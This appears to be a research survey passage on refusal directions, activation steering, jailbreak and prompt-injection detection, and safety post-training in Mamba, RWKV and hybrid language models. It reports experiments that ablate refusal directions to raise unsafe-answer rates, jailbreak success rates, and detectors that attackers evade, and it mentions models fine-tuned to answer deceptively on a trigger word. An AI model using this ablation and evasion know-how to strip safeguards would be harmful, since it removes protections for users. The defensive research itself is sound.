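In one demonstration, they computed a vector from an instruction to use French and an instruction to write in English. They added it to RWKV's state only once, just before the reply, whereas activation steering normally adds its vector at every token. The model then told its story in French. This fits the later finding by Afendulev and colleagues that small hybrids take their reply language mainly from the recurrent state, but it is a single story, not a measured success rate.

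The second method, the tuned lens, predicts the next token from a middle layer's activations. It worked on Mamba and RWKV much as it does on transformers, with better predictions from later layers.

The third looks for knowledge that a model does not reveal in its answers. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned "Bob". They trained probes to recognize correct answers on easy questions without Bob, then tested them on harder questions with Bob. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Averaged over eleven tasks, a probe based on the difference between two averages scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. In both models it scored close to 0.5 on two of the arithmetic tasks.

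### Reading and steering the recurrent state

Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which the next layer reads. Most probes also read this sum, but a recurrent model's state may hold information that does not appear in the residual stream at the current token.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found a way to read words from both residual streams and recurrent states. Across 1,000 texts, they measured how a small change in a layer's state affects the model's final activations at the same token and later ones. They used the average effect to estimate which words a given state makes the model more likely to produce.

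One test prompt was a question about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentions Seattle. In one layer of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the end. By contrast, for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never in the state's top 100.

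In all six kinds of task, Mamba-2's state revealed the intermediate concept better than the residual stream did, and combining the two worked best in five. A harm probe that reads only the residual stream might therefore miss an earlier request that the state still holds, though Wang and Reid did not test harmful requests.

They also inserted a word into the state or the residual stream and asked the model to name it. A Nemotron 3.5 hybrid named the word in 93 of 99 trials when it was inserted into the state and in none when it was inserted into the residual stream. Mamba-3 named it in 49 of 101 trials with state insertion and 6 of 101 with residual-stream insertion. State insertion worked in only 4 of 99 trials in Mamba-2 and never in the original Mamba.

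Getting a model to say a word is easier than getting it to use the concept. If an edit replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about the language spoken there, the answer should become Spanish, but the models often just named the new concept. In Mamba-3, steering the state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, while steering the state and the residual stream together never did. Steering towards refusal could likewise make a model produce the words of a refusal without declining the request.

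Other work on steering state-space models aims to improve general performance. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied selected activations by a constant and report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the text they report a 17.5% gain for Mamba on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about its output, but their table lists 72.5% both with and without steering.

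### A refusal direction shared between architectures

Earlier work found that a transformer's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. In the most direct test of refusal, Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether recurrent models have the same direction.

The refusal direction u is a difference of means:

u = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

μ_harmful is the average activation on harmful prompts, and μ_harmless is the average on harmless prompts. Dividing their difference by its length leaves only its direction, u. If each activation had two numbers, averages of (5, 2) and (1, 2) would give the direction (1, 0), because only the first number differs between the averages. To steer towards refusal, the experimenter adds a multiple of u to the activations while the model writes its reply.

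Bosco and Srinivasan first tested where in Falcon-Mamba-7B a probe can detect that a prompt is harmful. They matched harmful and harmless prompts for length and wording, so that a probe of surface features scored only 0.54. A probe of the step size, which controls how strongly each token updates the state, scored 0.95, and a probe of the block's output scored 0.99. Step-size probes also detected harmful prompts in base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, which suggests that models learn to recognize harm largely in pretraining.

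But a readable signal does not necessarily control behaviour. Replacing the step size with a constant hardly changed the refusal rate (91.7% before and 95.8% after, on 24 prompts), and harm was still readable at the block output.

#### Why a rotation is stronger evidence

Llama's refusal direction has no meaning in Falcon-Mamba without conversion, because the two models arrange their activations differently. The unconverted direction is almost perpendicular to Falcon-Mamba's own. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran both models on the same prompts and looked for a matrix that converts Llama's activations into Falcon-Mamba's.

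When a general matrix is used to convert directions from one model to another, it can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can bend an unrelated direction towards the target model's refusal direction. In tests, even random directions sometimes had a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the refusal direction after conversion. A match after this kind of conversion is therefore weak evidence that the two models represent refusal in the same way.

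They avoided much of this problem by allowing only a rotation R:

minimize ‖R X_source − X_target‖, subject to RᵀR = I

Corresponding columns of X_source and X_target hold the two models' activations for the same prompt. Because RᵀR = I, R preserves all lengths and angles. If two requests are far apart in Llama's activations but close together in Falcon-Mamba's, no rotation can make both match. A good fit means the prompts form a similar arrangement in the two models.

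A harm probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba scored 1.00. When the rotation was computed from mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33. A harder test left one category of harm out of the fitting and scored the probes on that category. On discrimination, the most difficult category, the rotated probe scored 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. The two probes scored high and low on the same categories, which would be unlikely if the models represented harm differently.

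A rotation is still flexible enough to turn any one direction into any other, and in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as a general matrix. The fit also used both harmful and harmless prompts, so it could line up the difference between them directly. Leaving out one category of harm reduces this concern but doesn't remove it, because the fit still includes the others. A rotation fitted only on harmless prompts would be a stricter test.

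#### What happens when the direction is removed

To test whether the transferred direction has a causal effect on refusal, Bosco and Srinivasan removed Llama's rotated direction from three other models and counted unsafe answers to harmful prompts. As a control, they removed a random direction, rotated the same way and made perpendicular to the refusal direction.

| Model and place of removal | Unchanged | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
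|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, output of the recurrent part | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 (hybrid), attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is the clearest. Removing Llama's refusal direction had about the same effect as removing the model's own, which gave 41.5% unsafe answers, while removing a random direction had no effect. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction also made many answers unsafe.

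In Zamba2, refusal depended mostly on the output of the Mamba layers, and the effect at the attention output was too small to be conclusive. This resembles the split-prefill results for reply language and persona. But this experiment changed the layers' outputs, not their memory, so it doesn't show that refusal depends on recurrent memory. Zamba2 also has more Mamba layers than attention layers, which could explain part of the difference.

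Transfer can help when a developer has few labelled examples for a new model. With equally small sets of labelled prompts from Falcon-Mamba, a direction transferred from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts in an unfamiliar category, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated from those prompts alone. Both detectors raised false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. The transferred direction had no advantage on familiar kinds of harm. Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that the same transfer could help someone remove refusals from a recurrent model whose weights are public.

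### Where to estimate the direction

The write site is the point where a layer has computed its output but not yet added it to the residual stream. This is the block output in Falcon-Mamba and the attention output in a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a direction estimated at the write site steers refusal much more reliably than one estimated in the residual stream.

They separated the place where they estimated the direction from the place where they added it. The table shows how often a jailbreak succeeded when the steering was equally strong. Without steering, the jailbreak succeeded 98% of the time in both models.

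| Direction estimated at | Vector added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

When the direction came from the write site, it made little difference where the vector was added. The difference between 15% and 23% for Mistral is within the margin of error. When the direction came from the residual stream, the defence failed completely in Falcon-Mamba.

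The 100% figure overstates the danger because the automated judge counted many of these replies as unsafe even though they were repetitive nonsense. An existing method that steers in the residual stream had the same problem. Only about a tenth of its replies to harmful prompts were coherent.

The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so the average difference in its activations between harmful and harmless prompts probably includes much besides refusal. Role-play jailbreaks provide some evidence for this. In two transformers, the direction that the role-play prompt added had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to 0.76 with the refusal direction in the residual stream, but only −0.11 to 0.17 at the write site. Steering along the residual-stream refusal direction would therefore also steer towards the role-play persona.

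The residual stream's direction can still be useful. In Llama, a push of 5% of the normal activation size reduced attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent, but at 10%, more than a quarter of the replies became incoherent. In RWKV-6, even a push four times the normal activation size had no effect. For Llama and Falcon-Mamba, the practical difference is that the residual stream has a much narrower range of usable strengths.

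In a control experiment, the output of a transformer layer's feed-forward component also gave a good refusal direction, even though that component processes each token separately. The write site is therefore useful because it captures a component's new contribution before it is added to the residual stream, whether or not the component moves information between tokens. A developer who moves a refusal probe to a new architecture has to find this site and estimate the direction again.

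### Refusal steering as a defence

Bosco and Srinivasan used the write-site direction in the defence described earlier, which steers the whole reply towards refusal if a detector finds harm in the prompt. The table shows the results against prefix injection, a jailbreak meant to control how the reply begins.

| Model | Architecture | Write site | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
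| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space | Block output | 98% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | Attention output | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | Attention output | 25% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | Recurrent | Output of the recurrent part | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | Attention output | 31.7% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B | Hybrid | Mamba output | 31.7% | 5% |

Attack success fell in all four architecture families, but the results for RWKV-6 and Zamba2 should be read with caution. The RWKV-6 test used only 40 prompts, and the margins of error before and after steering overlap. At Zamba2's Mamba output, the detector flagged every harmless prompt in a jailbreak template as harmful, even after extra training, which makes it unusable in practice. At Zamba2's attention output, adding the refusal direction worked very well but removing it had little effect, so a vector can evidently trigger refusal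 at a site the model doesn't normally rely on to refuse.

Steering also needs a model that has learned to refuse. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model based on Mamba-2 that rarely refuses harmful requests, a probe could detect harm perfectly, but steering never produced refusals. Weak steering changed nothing, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

#### The detector does most of the work

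Returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector finds harm is much simpler than steering and works just as well. In a direct comparison on Falcon-Mamba, both methods reduced attack success to 0%. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 46.3% with steering and 47.5% with the fixed message, compared with 32.5% for the unmodified model. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore present steering as evidence about how refusal works, not as a better defence.

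Without the detector, steering made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Adding the detector reduced this to 12%, the same rate as the unmodified model, but the detector's training had included prompts of this kind.

An attacker can also try to evade the detector. In one test on Falcon-Mamba, the detector still caught all 100 prompts after an automated search for text that would defeat the defence, and attack success was 1%. A similar search against a transformer raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. In RWKV-6, one widely known jailbreak evaded the detector every time.

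#### Role-play and other limits

Steering reduced the success rate of role-play attacks on Falcon-Mamba from 81.5% to 30%. Many replies began with a refusal but then complied. On Mistral, steering raised the success rate of these attacks from 63.5% to 78%.

Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the persona keeps returning from the context as the model writes. Falcon-Mamba has no attention layers, so its recurrent state must carry the persona forward, perhaps with help from the reply already written. Also suppressing a separate persona direction reduced attack success to 17.5%, but this did not work at the write sites of RWKV-6 or Zamba2. Steering the state, as Paulo and colleagues did, might stop the persona from returning, but neither study tested this against role-play attacks.

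The models all had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and there was only one safety-trained version each of RWKV-6 and Zamba2. The prompts were short, except in the earlier test with appended sentences. A direction estimated on short prompts may not work after 100,000 tokens, particularly if the recurrent state has moved outside its trained range. An experimenter could test this by estimating the direction again at several context lengths and checking whether it changes.

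### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

A detector can also identify the jailbreak itself, even in a model without refusal training. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025) tested this on the transformer GPT-J and on a model they call Mamba-2 in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* The files they cite belong to Mamba-2.8b, a first-generation Mamba model despite its name.

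For each layer, they put the activations into a three-dimensional table with axes for prompts, token positions and the numbers in each activation. They approximated the table as a sum of simple patterns. Each prompt's weights on these patterns formed a short list of numbers, which a standard classifier used to predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak.

The best classifiers using the output of Mamba's middle layers reached an F1 score of about 93 to 94% on 400 prompts, compared with 79% or less for early layers. Classifiers using GPT-J's activations reached 94.5% on 240 prompts. The recurrent model's activations therefore separated the two groups of prompts about as well as the transformer's.

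The scores may reflect the wording of the prompts more than their intent, because jailbreaks often have a recognizable style and the study did not match the harmless prompts for wording. The study also appears to have computed the patterns from all the prompts before dividing them into training and test sets, whereas a deployed detector would have to apply patterns computed from earlier prompts to new ones.

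In a larger study, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared the same Mamba model with seven transformers and again found that activations separated the two groups of prompts well. They also tried a defence that skips the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting broken text as a success, and left 94 of 100 harmless replies intact. They tested it only on a Llama transformer whose refusals had been removed. In a recurrent model, skipping a layer completely would also stop that layer from updating its state, which could affect the rest of the conversation.

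### Methods that depend on attention weights

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that during a successful prompt injection, certain attention heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. Their detector adds up the last token's attention to the original instruction, averages this over those heads and raises an alarm if the result is too low. It worked well on five transformers with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and needed no examples of real attacks.

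Long contexts make prompt injections harder to detect even in transformers. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested an attention-based detector on AgentDojo, where attacks hide in the data an agent gets from its tools. The detector did little better than guessing for most model families, which Kawasaki and Lee attribute to long, structured tool outputs.

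Following the detector's published code, they define a head's focus score as

attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

Suppose a 50-token instruction gets ten times as much attention per token as the data. The score is 83% with 100 tokens of harmless data but 9% with 5,000, even though there is no attack. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the simple average over heads with a trained classifier that gives each head its own weight. This helped on agent benchmarks, but detectors trained on other data still had trouble with AgentDojo.

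Increasing the attention a model gives an instruction can also strengthen it. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), multiplies the attention on instruction tokens in every head. If an instruction gets 3% of a head's attention, multiplying its weight by ten and rescaling the total to one raises its share to about 24%. InstABoost matched or beat other steering methods on 15 tasks. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes two related methods, PASTA, which raises attention to chosen text in selected heads, and SEKA, which changes the keys before the model computes its attention weights. Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues used against instruction drift, also works by raising attention to the instruction.

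#### What a hybrid leaves of them

Researchers can still apply these methods to a hybrid's attention layers, but those layers show only part of how the model uses an instruction. Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent layers, whether Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, help determine what the attention layers retrieve. An attention map can therefore show which text the model retrieved without showing why.

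An injection detector might still work if the attack makes the attention layers attend to the attacker's instruction, but it could miss an attack that changes the reply's language or persona mainly through the recurrent state. Boosting attention to an instruction may also be insufficient, because small hybrids rarely follow a language instruction from the KV cache alone. But the boosted attention output feeds later recurrent layers and might restore the instruction there. Testing InstABoost on a hybrid with its recurrent state removed would show whether this happens.

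Sparse attention adds another obstacle. Tokens the selector doesn't pick have no attention weight to multiply, so the booster would also have to change the selector.

#### Attention-like maps from Mamba

A recurrent layer has no attention weights, but its equations make it possible to calculate how much each earlier token contributes directly to the current output. Expanding the update equation from the beginning of the text gives

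outputₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aₛ₊₁ Bₛ xₛ

The factor in front of xₛ acts like an attention weight. It combines what the layer wrote at token s, how much of that survived later updates, and how the layer reads its state at token t. Mohan and colleagues used a map of this kind, based on a method by Ali and colleagues, to help choose which Mamba activations to steer. They did not test whether the map can reveal prompt injections or strengthen instructions.

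These maps differ from attention in ways that matter for both uses. The factors can be negative and needn't add up to one, so an instruction has no fixed share of the total, and contributions can cancel out. The map also includes only direct contributions within one layer. If an assistant keeps answering in Portuguese because its recent replies are in Portuguese, the map shows the contribution of those replies and not that of the original rule.

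To track an operator's rule without a full map, software could save the state at the end of the system prompt and calculate how much of it survives later updates. In Mamba-2, this requires only the saved state and one running product of retention factors per head. A steep drop would indicate that the direct trace of the prompt is fading, even if there is no attack. This calculation would follow the system prompt specifically, unlike the monitors for state overwriting discussed earlier.

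Boosting that trace would be less useful than boosting attention, because multiplying a nearly vanished contribution by ten still leaves very little. With a recurrent model, the software would need to save a copy of the early state and add it back to the current one, which would be a form of state steering. The French story suggests that this could work for reply language, but no known study has tested it on an operator's rules in a long conversation.

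## What happens to alignment in post-training and architecture conversion

Developers have to refit probes and steering vectors for a recurrent model, but they can reuse the training methods that teach refusal and instruction following. Those methods need only the probabilities a model assigns to text, which every language model provides. The same training can still affect two architectures differently. Developers can also convert a trained transformer into a recurrent or hybrid model, but it is unclear how much of the transformer's alignment the converted model keeps.

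### Training objectives that fit any language model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the loss for a prompt x and a reply y as

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model gives to each token of the reply. To teach refusal, developers include harmful prompts paired with refusals. According to the same paper, making these about 5% of the examples is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

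Preference optimization uses pairs of replies, one better than the other. In its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss is

loss = −log σ(β(r_better − r_worse)), with r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the model before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable.

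None of these objectives refers to attention or to a recurrent state. In a recurrent layer, training also adjusts the weights that set decay and writing strength, so it could teach a model to preserve its operator's rules, but only if the examples are long enough to reward this.

Fine-tuning on short chats does little to train the retention that a long conversation requires. If a rule and the reply that depends on it are 500 tokens apart, a head that retains 99.9% of its state per token still has 61% of the rule's original signal, and one that retains 99.99% has 95%. Both may be enough to follow the rule, so the training loss may barely differ between the two heads. After 10,000 tokens, the first head has 0.005% left and the second has 37%.

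Hybrids take less compute to train on longer texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter hybrid built to be comparable to the transformer Olmo 3 7B. The paper projects that generating the replies for a reinforcement-learning run at a length of 32,000 tokens would take 44,200 GPU-hours with the hybrid and 73,800 with Olmo 3.

### When training and serving code disagree

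A recurrent layer processes many tokens in parallel during training, but updates its state one token at a time when it generates text. The two computations are mathematically equivalent, but they round numbers differently, and each rounding error enters the state that the layer uses to compute later states.

Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they turned off two speed optimizations in vLLM, the software that ran the model. One compiles the model's code, which they suspect introduces small numerical differences that build up in the recurrent state. When they turned compilation back on but stored the state at 32 bits per number, the scores largely recovered. Turning compilation off raised the projected compute for the reinforcement-learning run to 58,900 GPU-hours.

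A software bug can look like an alignment failure. Bao (2026), in *Stuck on "A"*, converted a small transformer into a hybrid and trained it to adopt a persona. The first version of the code ignored the saved recurrent state, so the output was garbage from the second token on. Several tests that seemed to show the model had not learned its persona were measuring this bug instead. Evaluators of a recurrent model should therefore run refusal and system-prompt tests on the software that operators will use.

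Reinforcement learning adds another mismatch. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that NVIDIA updated the model's weights during this training while replies were still in progress, and did not recompute the KV cache. A single reply can therefore contain tokens from different versions of the model. If the recurrent state also carries over, it mixes contributions from those versions.

### Safety training in NVIDIA's hybrids

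NVIDIA's reports describe ordinary safety training, with no special step for the recurrent layers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company paired unsafe prompts with several styles of refusal and used a content-safety classifier to filter the replies.

*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a more elaborate procedure. Classifiers first assign each prompt a type of reply, such as a refusal with a brief explanation or an answer to the harmless part of the request. A model then writes a short reasoning trace about the prompt's safety, followed by a reply that fits the policy. The prompts cover jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Reinforcement learning adds one set of tasks that penalizes needless refusals and another that trains resistance to jailbreaks. For the jailbreak tasks, NVIDIA attacked an early version of the model and kept the prompts that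 worked.

NVIDIA also generated 279,116 customer-service conversations in 838 domains, each with its own policy, and trained the model on the successful ones. The previous model had only 15,588 such conversations. The task resembles that of an assistant with a system prompt, and training on it may teach the model to keep a policy in memory for the length of a typical service conversation.

The first stage of fine-tuning alone might not have taught the model well how to refuse a request after a long document. Such a refusal is a short output to a long input, and the model at first got much worse at tasks with that pattern. The loss was an average over all output tokens, so a conversation with 9,900 output tokens counted 99 times as much as one with 100. NVIDIA added a second stage that weights every conversation equally and includes inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and performance recovered.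 The same problem could occur in a transformer.

According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher" for the later Nemotron 3.5 models by comparing its replies with those of Gemma 4 31B. Gemma has no recurrent state, so the standard for a hybrid's chat behaviour came from a non-recurrent model.

The results table for Nemotron 3 Super has no safety scores, so it doesn't show how well the safety training worked.

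### Hybrids beside transformers

Olmo Hybrid offers the cleanest comparison of post-training because Merrill and colleagues applied the Olmo 3 recipe to it with only small changes to the first-stage data. Each pair in the table lists Olmo 3's score first and Olmo Hybrid's second.

| After this stage | IFEval (rules for the output) | IFBench (rules for the output) | AlpacaEval (general chat) | MATH | AIME 2024 (mathematics) |
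|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 77.9 / 80.4 | 30.0 / 31.6 | 43.9 / 49.0 | 94.4 / 93.8 | 69.6 / 66.2 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 81.7 / 81.5 | 27.4 / 29.0 | 21.8 / 25.6 | 65.1 / 66.7 | 6.7 / 6.7 |
| DPO | 82.0 / 80.5 | 29.3 / 33.3 | 43.3 / 56.3 | 79.6 / 72.9 | 23.5 / 10.1 |

The final hybrid follows instructions about as well as the transformer, slightly worse on one test and slightly better on the other. But DPO on identical data raised the transformer's MATH score by 14.5 points and the hybrid's by 6.2, while the hybrid gained more on general chat. There was only one run of each model, and the hybrid's sensitivity to serving settings may have lowered some of its scores. Still, a developer can't assume that a recipe tuned on a transformer will have the same effect on a hybrid.

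Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so the comparison is between two forms of bounded memory, each combined with some full attention. Merrill and colleagues did not test safety, which they name as a question for future work. The weights of both models are public, so other researchers could run the same refusal tests on each.

In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report safety scores for a widely used hybrid model. They translated 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench test into other languages and combined some with jailbreaks. To measure needless refusals, they also replaced the harmful words with harmless ones. Lower scores are better in every column.

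| Model | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, translated | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful replies, with jailbreak | Harmless prompts refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (hybrid) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | Under 0.1% | 31.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
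| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 26.6% |

The hybrid is among the safest models in the table, and without a jailbreak it refuses few harmless prompts. All the models' refusal figures for harmless prompts are probably too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

These scores show that a model with recurrent layers can learn to refuse as reliably as good transformers, at least on short prompts. We can't conclude from them that recurrence helps, because the models also had very different post-training. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of model safety, concludes that post-training determines a model's balance of safety and usefulness more than anything else.

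### Attention amnesia

Fine-tuning a model for one task can make it worse at another. Zhou and colleagues found that training on written mathematical solutions weakened long-range retrieval in hybrid models converted from transformers, an effect they call attention amnesia. The table gives scores on their hardest hidden-fact test at 256,000 tokens and on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Retrieval, repaired | Maths before | Maths after | Maths, repaired |
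|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 40.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
| HypeNet-2B | 23.4% | 10.6% | 30.2% | 4.7% | 34.4% | 33.7% |
| HypeNet-5B | 75.2% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 4.7% | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| HypeNet-9B | 52.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 17.6% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Retrieval over shorter distances often held up or improved. On the same test at 32,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B rose from 53.0% to 98.2%.

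#### How the queries and keys drift

Training changes an attention layer's queries and keys through the score eₜₛ that token t gives to an earlier token s. The gradient of the loss L with respect to this score is

∂L/∂eₜₛ = Aₜₛ Gₜ · (vₛ − v̄ₜ)

Aₜₛ is the resulting attention weight, Gₜ describes how the loss depends on the head's output, vₛ is the value at token s, and v̄ₜ is the weighted average of all the values. A distant token that gets almost no attention produces almost no gradient. Each step in a worked solution also depends mainly on the steps just before it. In HypeNet-2B, Zhou and colleagues measured a gradient that shrank roughly exponentially with distance.

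Fine-tuning therefore adapts the queries and keys to nearby tokens, and little in the data preserves their ability to match distant ones. In HypeNet-5B's most affected layer, 25 of 32 heads shifted their attention towards closer tokens. A hybrid has few attention layers, so little else in the model can compensate when those layers shift this way.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof that the average size of the gradient must shrink in this way, but the proof has a gap. It limits the size of the average gradient, which can be small just because positive and negative values cancel out, and then treats this as a limit on the average size. The measurements are therefore better evidence of the shrinkage than the theorem.

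The same kind of training can also lower a pure transformer's score. At 64,000 tokens, Mistral-7B's score fell from 81.0% to 4.8%, though Qwen2.5-7B's hardly changed.

#### Restoring the old weights

The repair, called QK-Restore, restores only the query and key weights from before fine-tuning and needs no further training. Tests on HypeNet-2B support the explanation. On a somewhat easier retrieval test at 128,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 48.4%. Restoring the queries and keys together raised this to 83.2%, while restoring only the values lowered it to 36.6%. Freezing the queries and keys during fine-tuning gave 76.4%, which was less than restoring them afterwards.

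The repair is often incomplete. On that easier test at 256,000 tokens, it raised HypeNet-9B's score only from 9.4% to 19.6%, well short of the level before fine-tuning. It barely helped Mistral. With a second set of reasoning traces, HypeNet-5B's retrieval score on the hardest test apparently rose from 75.2% to 91.4% during fine-tuning, then fell to 79.4% after the repair. The paper's text nevertheless describes this case as a recovery.

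#### What this could mean for safety fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues did not test refusal, system prompts or fine-tuning on safety data, but their control experiment is mildly reassuring. After ordinary instruction tuning without reasoning traces, HypeNet-9B's score on the hardest retrieval test rose from 52.0% to 86.8%, and its IFEval score from 14.0% to 27.2%. Fine-tuning on short prompts and direct refusals may be harmless too. Safety data with a reasoning trace before each reply, such as NVIDIA's, is closer to the data that caused the damage, though NVIDIA's traces are short.

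If a hybrid lost long-range retrieval, it would probably lose exact rules first. An assistant might stop applying its 50-dollar refund limit but still answer in Portuguese, because small hybrids take their reply language mainly from the recurrent state. It might also fail to connect the parts of a harmful request spread over a long conversation.

Training on reasoning can also weaken refusal directly. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation of reasoning ability systematically degrades safety. *aiXamine* found that one such method made Qwen2.5-14B, a transformer, far less resistant to adversarial prompts, while another method made it more resistant. Restoring queries and keys would not help a model that can still find the harmful text but has become more likely to comply.

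An evaluator can separate the two problems by testing the model with the same harmful request twice, once in a short prompt and once split into pieces across a long one. They should repeat both tests after any repair, because restoring old weights might also remove useful functions that the attention layers gained in safety training, such as tracking who wrote an instruction.

### Converting a transformer step by step

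The HypeNet models came from linearization, which replaces a trained transformer's attention layers and retrains the result briefly. This costs far less than training a new model. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, compared seven recurrent designs using one procedure:

1. Copy the transformer's weights into the new model, called the student, and put a recurrent layer in place of every attention layer.
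2. Train each recurrent layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaced, by minimizing the squared difference between them.
3. Train the student to match the original model's activations in each layer.
4. Train the whole student to predict text and to give each possible next token about the same probability as the original model does.

The second and third steps used 80 million and 160 million tokens of web text, out of a total of 3 billion. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Gated DeltaNet student kept 94.2% of the original's average score on seven tests, and plain linear attention kept 70.9%.

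Such percentages can overstate how well a conversion worked, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B kept 47.9% of its average score with its attention deleted, and hardly more, 50.5%, after a conversion to linear attention.

Exact recall degrades most. After training on 10 billion tokens, Haller and colleagues' best student model found a hidden passkey 99.4% of the time in 512 tokens of text but only 29.8% in 4,000. They attribute the drop to the model's limited state. However, their first experiment trained on 512-token sequences, and if this student was trained on the same length, its unfamiliarity with longer texts could explain part of the drop.

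Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, use an intermediate model to make the conversion less abrupt. They first train a linear attention layer to imitate softmax attention. They then build a Mamba layer that initially computes the same function as the linear attention layer, with its decay switched off, and train it further. A converted 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original, but did worse on some tasks that require recall from the context. Pythia is a base model with no refusal training, so this experiment could not test whether refusals survive conversion.

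### What survives conversion

Haller and colleagues tried two ways of producing a student that follows instructions. In the first, they converted a base model and then fine-tuned it on instructions. The best student scored 45.1% on IFEval, compared with 56.7% for a transformer with the same fine-tuning. In the second, they converted a model that already followed instructions, and the best student scored 47.1%, compared with 60.2% for the original. Both students reached nearly four fifths of the transformer's score. But the second procedure also used instruction data in its final step, so the result doesn't show how much of the original's ability to follow instructions the student would have kept without it.

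Converting a model's architecture can damage abilities that text-prediction tests don't detect. Bao replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Kimi Delta Attention. After training on ordinary text, the converted model predicted new text nearly as well as the original, but it scored only 28.8% on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam. The original scored 50.6%, and guessing would score 25%.

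To find the cause, Bao took 161 other questions and asked each one four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. The student chose "A" 81% of the time. On 106 questions, it chose the same letter in all four versions, so it was following the letter rather than the answer's content. Bao then trained it for 1,000 steps on multiple-choice questions, poetry and translation. The C-Eval score rose to 41.3%, and the number of questions on which the student always chose the same letter fell to 47. The student had probably kept much of its knowledge, but it had lost the link between that knowledge and the answer letters.

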